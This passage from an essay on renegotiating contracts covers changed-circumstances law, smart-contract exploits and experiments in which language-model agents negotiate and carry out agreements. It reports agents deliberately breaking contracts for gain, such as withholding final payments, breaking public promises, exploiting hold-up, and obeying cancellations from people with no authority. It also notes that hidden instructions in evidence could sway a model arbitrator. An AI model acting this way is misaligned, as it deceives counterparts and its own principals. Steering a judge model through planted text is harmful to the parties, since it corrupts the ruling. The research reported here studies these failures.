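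Five years after Hungary's notice, the International Court of Justice found that both states had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force. It left them to decide what to do with the river, and ordered them to negotiate in good faith and, unless they agreed otherwise, to compensate each other.

International lawyers regard Article 62 as nearly a dead letter. One, cited in Kulaga's *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (2019), compares the doctrine to a car that has never left the garage. That slightly exaggerates, since the European Union's top court relied on the doctrine in 1998 to uphold the suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia (Kokott and Hoffmeister, *A. Racke GMBH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*). Hardship disputes under the UNIDROIT Principles also seem uncommon. The UNILEX database's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* lists 40 decisions under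 the article that defines hardship, including those where the party claiming hardship lost.

Courts have good reason to be strict, because a party can cause a change of circumstances itself. Kulaga discusses how the British Attorney General suggested in 2019 that a fundamental political change in Northern Ireland might let the United Kingdom leave the "backstop", an arrangement for avoiding a hard border in Ireland. Critics replied that nobody could later call a change unforeseen if the government had discussed it before concluding the treaty. Kulaga finds it more striking that a change in one party's domestic policy could count at all. The buyer in the data-processing job could do something similar by switching to a new file format and declaring the old output useless. UNIDROIT's third condition rules this out, but only if the court can find out who caused the change.

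### When the programs do something unexpected

Changed-circumstances rules deal with surprises in the world. An automated contract can also go wrong because a program does something its owner did not expect, as in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers so that others could trade. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its quoting program accordingly. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's exchange ran short of normal offers.

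B2C2, a trading firm on the exchange, used software that calculated prices from other people's offers. The software would have stopped working without any, so the director who wrote it had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. When the exchange automatically closed the positions of two customers who were trading with borrowed ether, it bought at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, that ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

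Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Its terms said a filled order was irreversible, but Quoine pointed to a notice on its website that reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", and to clauses that let it change the terms at any time. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that nothing in the contract allowed Quoine to cancel the trades on its own. A platform that wants the power to correct its users' contracts should therefore get their clear agreement beforehand.

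Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. The law can undo a contract when one side knew about the other's mistake, but these contracts were between programs, so the court looked at what the programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a law firm's note, explains that for the trades to be void, the programmer must have known, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and must have acted to take advantage of this. The court considered the programmer's knowledge up to the moment of the contract, whereas the trial judge had considered it only at the time of writing the software. *Algorithmic Contracts* notes that the test also covers a programmer who later learns of a likely mistake and leaves the program running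 to exploit it. B2C2's programmer had not contemplated such a mistake, so the trades stood.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have let a court set a contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. Under the majority's test, a trader who sets an extreme fallback price as a precaution can keep a windfall, but one who sets the same price to catch other people's errors cannot. Under Mance's test, both would have to return the windfall.

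B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and the court treated this as significant. A language-model agent may choose a price that no programmer wrote. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in such a case. If nobody at the supplier's firm chose the price, a court may have no one's knowledge to examine.

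The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law offers a different rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 and which states can enact if they wish. In the text that UNCITRAL (2025) published, Article 7 makes a party responsible for its system's actions even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute them. Article 8, which is for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, prevents the other side from relying on an action if

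- the first party could not reasonably have expected its system to take that action, and
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose the buyer's agent mistakenly agrees after the event to pay 900 for the variant. The agent's action counts as the buyer's, but the supplier probably could not enforce the agreement, because a price nine times the variant's value is a clear sign of a mistake. Article 8 does not require the supplier to have intended to exploit the mistake. A price of 140 would not be such a sign, because a buyer still bound by the old contract has good reason to pay it.

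Article 8 doesn't help with the event itself. When the agents signed for the old output at 90, both did what their principals expected.

Contracts can also define what counts as unexpected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) find no common definition and offer three in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, a working draft for the European Law Institute. An outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or if it departs from the settings the user gave the system. The last option could be abused if the settings are private, because a buyer could give its agent an unusually narrow limit, keep the deals that turn out well and disown the others. The draft partly guards against this by requiring the settings to match any limits in the contract. Article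 8's condition about what the other side knew would also help.

### Code that someone can amend

A court can order a party to pay, but it cannot make a smart contract run differently. To do that, someone must be able to change the contract's code or the blockchain's records.

In 2016 Ethereum's users changed its records even though no clause provided for it. The DAO, an investment fund run as a program on Ethereum, had raised ether worth about $150 million. That June an attacker noticed that the program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance. By repeating the request before the balance changed, the attacker withdrew the same money repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into an offshoot of the fund, where the program's rules froze it for several weeks.

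The fund's terms gave the code priority over any explanation of it, and the code had no way to reverse the withdrawals. Ethereum's developers therefore released software for the whole network that moved the ether to a contract that could only refund investors. Most of the network switched to the new software in July. A minority objected that nobody was supposed to be able to rewrite the ledger, and kept the old version running as a separate network, Ethereum Classic.

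This rescue depended on unusual conditions. The freeze gave people time to act, the theft was large enough to concern the whole network, and it was fairly obvious who should get the money back. A dispute over a data-processing job would be too small for people to split a network over it.

Many later smart contracts include an amendment procedure that doesn't depend on a list of events written in advance. Someone may hold an upgrade key, a password-like code that authorises new instructions. A time delay may give users notice before a change takes effect. Holders of a digital token may vote on changes, usually with one vote per token.

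The escrow program for the data-processing job could give one key each to the buyer, the supplier and an arbitrator, and let any two of them redirect the 90. The buyer and supplier could then agree on new terms without the arbitrator. If they disagree, the arbitrator chooses a side. But the buyer and the arbitrator could also take back the 90 after the supplier has delivered. Since the buyer could offer a bribe of almost 90, the arbitrator should have at least 90 to lose in deposits or future fees. If the supplier could prove the corruption only half the time, the arbitrator should have at least 180 to lose.

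A delay before a change takes effect mainly protects people who can leave. A depositor who dislikes a planned change can withdraw the money first, but the supplier cannot recover the 25 it has spent on capacity. To be protected, the supplier would need a veto over changes, which it could then use to demand 140 for the variant.

Beanstalk, a lending and currency project on Ethereum, shows how someone can capture a voting system. Depositors voted on changes in proportion to their stake. In an emergency, a two-thirds vote could put a proposal into effect immediately once a day had passed since its submission. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited a day, and then took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which require no collateral because the borrower has to repay them within the same transaction. Depositing the borrowed money gave the attacker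 more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept more than $75 million.

The program followed its amendment rules throughout. Its designers needed to foresee who might control the votes, even if they did not need to foresee every emergency. They could have counted only deposits made before the proposal, so that a loan lasting seconds would have brought no votes. A further delay after the vote would have given depositors time to react, but it would also have slowed the response to a real emergency.

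The people who run a commitment system can also exploit it without changing its rules. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how those who arrange transactions on a blockchain can see what other users are about to do, simulate the result, and insert their own transactions just before or after. It also warns that a mediator who vouches for details that agents keep private can take bribes without risk if no single agent can prove that the mediator lied. An agent might also flood the network so that the mediator never receives a rival's commitment.

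### Norms that complete a contract

People often fill gaps without a court or a vote. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for every box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. The worker walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases either.

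Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the written terms are only part of the worker's contract. The law and the customs of her community add other terms, such as a duty to avoid needless damage. If she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, have to pay for the damage, get a bad reputation or simply feel guilty. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, and they expect a neutral, predictable process to fill any gaps, so they are willing to sign a contract they know is incomplete. The employer can rely on the worker to avoid a vase he forgot to mention, and the worker can rely on not having to finish the job if he locks her out.

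Programming a robot to protect vases would not be enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn in a new situation, and to count that condemnation against an action. They leave open whether robots will also need their own legal institutions.

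The argument is about the relationship between people and the AI systems they design, but it also applies to contracts between agents. Suppose everyone in the data-processing trade accepted that when a job loses its purpose, the supplier makes a reasonable substitute and keeps its original margin. The supplier in the running example would then charge 90 for the variant, even if no court or clause required it to. It could demand 140, but other buyers would hear of it and go elsewhere.

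Language models have made one part of this easier since 2018. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including court decisions and business correspondence, so a current model would infer without instructions that it should walk around the vase. But an agent can still break a norm it has learned. The worker faces consequences that an agent with a disposable identity can avoid, so the penalty for breaking a norm has to fall on the agent's principal or be taken from a deposit.

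Agents from different developers may also learn different norms. The supplier's agent might interpret fairness as keeping the original margin, and the buyer's agent might interpret it as sharing the loss. A new kind of event makes this worse because no trade custom clearly applies. People have courts to settle such disagreements, and agents would need something similar that is cheap enough for small contracts.

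### A language model as arbitrator

The data-processing job produces a joint gain of 15, which would not pay for an hour of a human arbitrator's time. A language model could read the contract, the messages and the test results in minutes for very little money. Unlike an escrow program, it could also consider whether the output was still useful and whether the variant was a reasonable substitute. The next section describes early experiments that test how well language-model judges do this.

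The agents could limit what the arbitrator decides. For example, the contract could let the arbitrator choose a substitute and estimate its cost, but fix the price at that cost plus the supplier's original margin of 30. A mistake of 5 in the estimated cost would then move the price by only 5. An arbitrator told only to be fair might instead choose 80, 90 or 105, and there are arguments for each.

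Another option is final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 90 is fair. If the supplier asks for 140 and the buyer offers 75, the arbitrator picks 75 because it is closer, and the supplier gets 15 less than the fair price. The supplier would have won with any price between 90 and 105. The rule gives both sides a reason to be moderate, but only if they can roughly predict what the arbitrator will consider fair.

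If a language model is the arbitrator, the agents can test it before they sign. They could give it hundreds of imaginary disputes and see how it rules, which no human judge would agree to. But a party could use the same access to search for arguments, or instructions hidden in a document, that reliably sway the model. Giving both sides equal access would help, although a large firm could pay for a longer search. The model could also receive the evidence in a standard format that leaves little room for hidden instructions.

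Both sides would have to know that the model they tested is the one that makes the ruling. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could establish this for neural networks the size of GPT-2, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time, but a useful arbitrator would be far larger. Tamper-resistant hardware may be more practical, though the parties would then have to trust its maker. They should also know which company trained the model and whether it has an interest in the outcome. If the supplier's agent runs on the same model as the arbitrator, the supplier may find it easier to predict which arguments will work.

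An AI arbitrator may not understand an event that the parties failed to foresee. The event may have happened after the model was trained, leaving it with only what the two sides tell it, or the model may mistake the event for a more familiar one. The contract could let the arbitrator refer hard cases to a person, but someone has to decide which terms apply until that person rules. If the old contract stays in force, the supplier can hold out for 140 in the meantime, which gives it a reason to make the case look hard.

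## How language-model agents make and keep agreements

Walmart already uses language-model agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In the paper's supply-chain experiments, language-model agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, but they took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have averaged 1.25. It is harder to tell whether the deals are good and whether the agents keep them.

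### Eleven weeks of catering

ContractSim, a test suite by Sajja and colleagues, simulates a supply contract from the first message to the last payment. One agent plays a customer with a $200 budget who wants pizza, pasta and soup, and another plays a caterer. They bargain in free text for up to 50 rounds. If they agree, the contract runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in even-numbered ones. Nobody enforces the contract, and the agents cannot talk or renegotiate after signing.

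The game has six versions. In the most predictable, ingredient prices never change and every order arrives in full. In the most uncertain, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 with equal probability, between half and all of each order arrives, and some of the caterer's stock spoils. Only the caterer knows these odds. Sajja and colleagues paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, and ran each pairing three times per version, for a total of 162 negotiations.

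The agents agreed in 159 of the negotiations. In four of the six versions, all nine pairings reached deals that would leave both sides better off if both kept to them. Only three pairings did so in the high-uncertainty version where the customer valued a pizza at $12. Allowing for lost deliveries, the ingredients cost the caterer about $8 on average, twice as much as in the calm version, so the agents had less to share. When the customer valued a pizza at $20, seven pairings reached such deals under the same uncertainty.

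Good deals did exist in the harder version. A simple bargaining program found some of them without seeing the other side's private information. The program opens with a high demand and gradually lowers it as the deadline approaches.

Without prompting, the agents included no contingency clauses in their contracts. ContractSim recognises four kinds, which let the caterer substitute one dish for another, carry a shortfall over to the next week, accept a deduction from its next payment, or end the contract after a breach. Well-chosen clauses would have earned both sides more without making the contract less reliable. The agents added clauses when the researchers told them to consider doing so, but their contracts were hardly any more complete or more likely to succeed.

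Substitution comes closest of the four to what the data-processing job needed. But ContractSim sets the exchange rate in advance, at one pizza for two pastas or four soups. The agents in that job could not have set a rate for a variant they had never thought of.

### Unable or unwilling

Sajja and colleagues studied contract performance separately from negotiation by generating 180 contracts and having the models carry them out against programs with known behaviour. One program always keeps the contract, another never pays or delivers anything, and a third keeps the contract until its partner breaks it. There were 4,860 games in total, including those between programs.

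The 16% to 90% range for broken contracts comes from games against the third program, which never cheats first. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of its contracts, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. The last payment falls due after the last delivery, so the caterer cannot retaliate. Breaking contracts left GPT-5.6 Sol about 6% better off than a customer that kept its word. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of contracts, GPT-5.6 Sol 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 16%.

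An agent may break a contract because it can't fulfill its terms. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which an agent promises something its deployment never allowed it to do. ContractSim's caterers had a milder version of this problem. Between 11% and 31% of their proposals were infeasible, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.5% of the customers' proposals.

But several results suggest that most of the breaches were deliberate. Sajja and colleagues varied the difficulty of the contracts, so that a careful caterer's chance of success ranged from 55% to 95%. If bad luck or poor planning had caused the breaches, the easier contracts should have been broken less often, but the breach rate hardly changed. It also didn't fall when the contracts included clauses that forgave shortfalls. When a program that planned its orders carefully acted as the caterer, it broke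 only 2.8% of the contracts.

The researchers also used a language model to help classify the agents' written reasoning. In this preliminary analysis, 93.6% of customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 55.6% of caterers'. The difference makes sense because a customer only has to pay the agreed amount, while a caterer can run out of tomatoes by mistake.

Sajja and colleagues told some agents not to be the first to break the contract, and told others that they were in a repeated game and might lose future business. These instructions cut breaches sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Telling agents to plan ahead under uncertainty had no significant effect, which again suggests that planning was not the main problem.

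However, agents given both instructions earned less for being honest. Customers' earnings fell towards those of the honest program, and caterers' earnings fell well below them. A principal therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out. Its partner cannot see whether they are there, so even if they make an agent reliable, they do not make its commitments credible.

The original instructions told the agents only to maximise their own gain, so they were arguably doing as they were told. Their behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about the models' character, but it still matters because many firms will give their agents similar instructions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models also break public promises out of self-interest in games played once.

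The ban on renegotiation may also have increased the number of breaches. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. It then stopped because it had calculated that it would lose less money by giving up the payments than by cooking. If the rules had allowed it, the caterer might have asked for a higher price or a smaller order. Renegotiation would not protect a caterer from a customer that withholds the last payment, but escrow would.

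### Contracts in code and contracts in prose

Wyse and colleagues tested enforced contracts in CT-Bench, a game in which two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must spend a chip of that colour, and one player starts with red chips while the other starts with blue. A player earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left. Players can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves, but the game doesn't enforce these promises. Without contracts, the six models, all older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, broke 32% of them on average. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

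Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree beforehand on which squares each would pay for. In the code version, a judge model turns the conversation into a list of squares and payers. Both players approve the list, and the game moves the chips automatically. In the text version, the conversation itself is the contract, and the judge rereads it at each move to decide whether it applies.

On 20 of the 80 boards, neither player could reach the goal without the other's chips. Both players finished in 79% of games on these boards with code contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with text contracts, which were enforceable but written in plain language.

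Text and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed four chips from each other, so they had to make further trades during the game. They proposed 3.0 further trades per game and accepted 1.4 with code contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with text contracts. When a player declined a trade, it cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under text and 74% under code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that text contracts made the models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed.

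This fits the numbers but doesn't explain why text has that effect. Players with a code contract had approved a short list and could count the squares missing from it, while players with a text contract had only a conversation to look back on. Adding an agreed summary to the text contracts would show whether the lack of a list explains the difference. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per type of contract, so the percentages are not very precise.

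Wyse and colleagues report that the judge applied the contracts very accurately. Sajja and colleagues found no errors when they checked a model's translation of ContractSim's final contracts into formal terms. These results are encouraging for using language models as arbitrators, but both models only had to work out what the parties had agreed, not decide what should happen in situations the agreement didn't cover.

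On another 40 boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The division was much less even when contracts transferred points instead of covering squares. On 39% of these boards, the contract gave points to only one side. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. These models therefore used their bargaining strength more when they bargained over points than when they divided up tasks. This is relevant to revising agreements, which usually involves a price.

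Neither CT-Bench nor ContractSim let agents change a contract after signing it, and both teams leave renegotiation to future work. Nothing unforeseen happened in either game. In one game, the caterer knew the odds of every price and loss, and in the other, the agents could see the board. Wyse and colleagues suspect that code contracts would do worse in volatile settings where nobody can foresee every outcome.

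### When an agreement can change partway through

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of renegotiation. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer has an option to purchase it at 15. If the option is final, the buyer will use it only when the seller has adapted the product, so the seller earns 7 by adapting. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can let it lapse and make one last offer, and the seller should accept almost any price because it has already spent the 8.

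Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the game and compared them with people in an earlier experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

| Contract | Human sellers who adapted | AI sellers that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None, buyer names the price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | 67.2% | 0% |
| Final option at 15 | 90.9% | 100% |

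The sellers were right to be wary, because when Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents what they would offer for an adapted product worth 22, none offered more than 1. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change any seller's decision about whether to adapt. The models also did more than repeat a textbook answer about options. In some games, Yao and colleagues set the option price so low that the buyer would purchase even an unadapted product, which made adapting a waste of money, and no seller adapted.

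These games also give some evidence on whether AI agents act on grievances. When the buyer could name a price, it nearly always offered 0 or 1, and every game in the main study that allowed such an offer ended in a sale. People often reject such offers out of resentment. But none of these sellers had invested anything, so the games do not show how an agent treats a partner that has just exploited its investment.

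Yao and colleagues recommend options that exclude renegotiation. That works when the parties know what they will want to trade, but it would be costly in the data-processing job. If the buyer held a final option to buy the old output at 90, it would let the option lapse after the event, and the rules would then forbid any other sale. The supplier would lose its 25, and the gain of 40 from the variant would be lost.

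Even when a change is legitimate, an agent has to keep track of it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant in a team's chat channel. For example, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and then somebody cancels. Only Alice, or someone she or the company's policy authorises, may cancel. The small model Qwen3.5-9B usually acknowledged Alice's own cancellation, but in 69% of runs it still carried out the promise when the condition was met. Larger models instead accepted cancellations from people who had no right to make them. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

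A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel corrected most of the larger models' mistakes. The smaller models also needed a record of which promises still stood. GPT-6 Luna, which made both mistakes, handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% when it also kept a ledger of its commitments. The data-processing agents would need such a ledger too, because a new deal for the variant is useless if the supplier's agent still delivers the old output. But Wei and colleagues tested only cancellation, so the agents did not have to negotiate new terms.

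In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied revision by majority vote. Five agents shared a fishery and could pass laws, written as short programs, that bound them all. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could pass laws survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the fishery shrank until it could not feed everyone, being able to pass laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down.

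How a law was presented strongly affected whether agents voted for it. Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in two forms. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later. Showing them the full program did not close the gap. An agent that approves a contract amendment from a summary could easily make the same mistake.

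Two other 2026 tests come close to a mid-contract surprise. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), simulated countries sign trade deals and reopen talks every four quarters, but the shocks start in the first quarter, so they never interrupt a deal signed in calmer conditions. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an agent chooses between four-week supplier contracts that are easy to leave and twelve-week contracts that lock in a price about 6% higher. A disruption may be building on the Suez route, and for its first week it looks identical to a false alarm. The choice between short and long terms is realistic, but the agent's instructions describe the possible disruption, so the agent has to detect it but does not have to cope with something it never thought of.

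### What contract frameworks for agents allow

Researchers have also started to write formal rules for contracts between agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. To prevent this, its contracts specify the inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and conditions for ending. A contract starts as drafted, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

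The framework has no state for amending an active contract. If the data-processing agents used it, they would have to terminate the old contract and draft another. Unless they had added an exit fee, cancellation would be free, which would leave the supplier 5 short and unwilling to invest.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) do let agents amend their agreements in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agreement has a version number, and either side can propose a new version, which takes effect only when both accept it. The old terms stand until then, so the supplier could still hold out for 140. Nguyen and colleagues did not need to address this because their agents work as a team on a shared mission. On such tasks, their system beat other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points.

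The proof-checking system of Ciliberto and colleagues would let the data-processing supplier change how it makes the output, but not which output it makes. The buyer and supplier might get around this by defining the goal more broadly, as any output that an expert model, like the one for hotels in the travel contract, rates as useful for the buyer's stated purpose. The variant would then qualify even though neither of them had thought of it, provided that the expert model correctly interpreted what had happened.

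### An experiment with a surprise in it

No experiment described here tests how agents with opposing interests respond when, after signing a contract, they face something neither had considered. The data-processing job could be used for such a test. Two models from different developers would agree on a price of 90 for the old output, and the supplier would decide whether to invest 25. Nothing would go wrong in most games, but in a few, both agents would learn after the investment that the old output is useless and that the variant is possible. The agents should keep no memory between games, or they would come to expect a surprise.

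The researchers would have to check that the event is unforeseen. They could give the same instructions to several hundred separate copies of each model, ask each copy to list everything that might go wrong, and keep only events that appear on none of the lists. Some copies will probably write something general, such as "the output may lose its value". An event that fits such a description is hard to specify but not strictly unforeseen, so the researchers should analyse those games separately. Even an event missing from every list is only probably unforeseen, because a model may think of more than it writes down.

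Five groups of agents would play under different rules for revising the contract. If the agents split any gain equally, the buyer should pay 140 in total when both agents must consent to a change, 95 when it can cancel for a fee of 15, and 80 when it can cancel for free. If the buyer can make one final offer while the old contract stands, it should pay 90. In the fifth group, nobody could change the contract.

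If cancellation were free, a supplier that thinks ahead would never invest, so the event would rarely matter. The games without an event would be just as informative, because they would show whether buyers invent emergencies to get a lower price. The buyers in Yao and colleagues' experiment took nearly everything when they made the last offer, so the agents would need to take turns making offers, with a penalty for delay, to have any chance of an equal split.

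For comparison, another set of agents should play the same games with instructions that state the event and its probability. If these agents switch to the variant and the surprised agents do not, the problem is the surprise rather than renegotiation itself.

Agents might also fail to switch because they don't see that the variant would help, or because each is holding out for a better price. The researchers could tell half of the surprised pairs that switching would leave them 100 better off in total. If these pairs then agreed much more often, the others probably hadn't noticed that switching would help. Using escrow in half of the games would distinguish a refusal to renegotiate from a refusal to pay. People should play the games as well, since the human sellers in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment often invested under a renegotiable contract that no AI seller would trust.

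## How the power to revise can be exploited

The AI sellers in Yao and colleagues' experiment refused to invest under a renegotiable contract because they expected the buyer to hold them up. An agent can also exploit a partner's willingness to revise by breaking the agreement and counting on forgiveness, taking risks and counting on a rescue, or falsely claiming that circumstances have changed.

### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

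Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma many times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each threatens to defect forever if the other defects once. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with this one. An agent that defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat should deter any agent whose δ is at least 1/2.

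Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players would carry out a threat to punish one defection by defecting forever. If the agents carry it out, each gets 1 per round, but if they overlook the defection and start again, each gets 3. Both agents thought cooperation was possible before the defection, and one defection gives them no reason to change their minds. But an agent that expects to be forgiven can defect to earn 5, propose a fresh start, and later do the same again.

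The remedy is a punishment that the victim profits from. After a defection, the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so it has no wish to forgive early. The offender gets 0. Defecting therefore earns 5 and then 0, while cooperating earns 3 and then 3, and after that the two paths are the same. Defection does not pay if

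5 + 0 × δ ≤ 3 + 3δ

which holds when δ is at least 2/3.

The offender also has to accept its own punishment. If it defects again, it gets 1 instead of 0, but the punishment restarts, which delays its return to 3. Accepting the punishment is better as long as δ is at least 1/3.

This punishment requires more patience than the threat to defect forever, which needed a δ of 1/2. A two-round punishment would work for δ as low as about 0.58. Below that, the offender would rather resist than submit.

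Farrell conjectured in 1983 that players of the repeated prisoners' dilemma could sustain only mutual defection if they were able to renegotiate. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproved this by showing that, if the players are patient enough, punishments that reward the punisher can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no position it can lead to is worse for both players than another position it can lead to. A stricter test also compares the agreement with other weakly renegotiation-proof agreements. The one-round punishment passes both tests, because any change that helped the offender would hurt the victim.

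That is no longer true if the agents can pay each other, as most trading agents can. The punishment round is worth 5 in total and a round of cooperation is worth 6, so the offender can pay the other agent to skip the punishment. If they split the extra 1 equally, the offender pays 2.5 and keeps 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.8 to deter it. If the offender can make a final offer, it pays only 2. A one-round punishment then deters nobody, and the agents would need a longer one.

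Other games have fewer suitable punishments, because the victim needs a way to hurt the offender without hurting itself. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms that choose how much to produce can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it, but if they compete on price, each needs almost a third. In a variant of rock, paper, scissors, no punishment survives renegotiation. However, *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) showed that almost every two-player game has at least one efficient agreement that passes the weak test if the players are patient. The theorem behind these results still holds, although *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) found and corrected a faulty step in its proof.

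In a series of data-processing jobs, the contract could entitle the buyer to the next job at 80 if the supplier cuts corners. The supplier would then lose 5 on that job instead of earning 5. The buyer would have little reason to waive this discount of 10. If the punishment were instead never to use the supplier again, the buyer might soon want to take it back. However, a buyer that profits from punishing also has a reason to complain about good work. Farrell and Maskin assume that both players can see what the other did, but here someone would have to check the work. The punishment also works only if the supplier still exists under the same name when the next job comes up.

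### Partners who expect a rescue

An agent can exploit leniency without breaking any terms. The economist János Kornai used "soft budget constraint" to describe how centrally planned economies kept unprofitable enterprises running. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) explains this practice with a lender that cannot tell good entrepreneurs from bad ones. Both kinds ask for $1. A good project returns more than $1 after a year. A bad one returns nothing after a year but would return, say, $1.50 after two years if the lender put in a second dollar.

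No lender would knowingly spend $2 to get $1.50 back. But after the first year the first dollar has already been spent, and a second dollar brings in $1.50, so the lender refinances the project. Bad entrepreneurs foresee this and apply for loans. The lender would like to deter them by announcing that it never refinances, but they know it will change its mind.

One remedy is a lender that has no money for a second loan. The entrepreneur could try another lender, but that lender would know less about the project, which makes a rescue less profitable and therefore less likely. However, slow but worthwhile projects may also go unfunded, such as one that needs $2 and returns $3 after two years. Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts that an economy with many small lenders will favor quick returns too heavily.

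The same problem can arise in the data-processing job. Suppose the buyer can spend 4 on examining its plans before it signs, which cuts the chance that no output will be useful from 20% to 5%. If no output is useful, the two sides lose their joint gain of 15 and the supplier's 25 is wasted, a combined loss of 40. The examination saves 15% of 40, or 6, on average, which is more than it costs. But the buyer's decision to do it depends on what it expects to pay if no output is useful.

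| Buyer expects to pay | Buyer's loss compared with a normal job | Average saving from the examination | Does the buyer spend 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1.5 | No |
| Exit fee of 15 | 25 | 3.75 | No |
| Exit fee of 30 | 40 | 6 | Yes |
| 60, the negotiated price of release from a binding contract | 70 | 10.5 | Yes |

A fee of 15 deters false emergencies but is too low to make the buyer careful. A fee of 30 makes the buyer bear exactly the joint loss, but it does so even when the event was nobody's fault. A buyer that expects to pay 60 would spend up to 10.5 on an examination worth 6. In the first two rows, the buyer neglects the search for things that could go wrong, so a buyer that expects leniency will also run into more events that it did not foresee.

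Expecting leniency also distorts the original bargain. A supplier that counts on raising its price later can bid 80, beat an honest rival that bids 90, and then ask for 10 more once the buyer depends on it.

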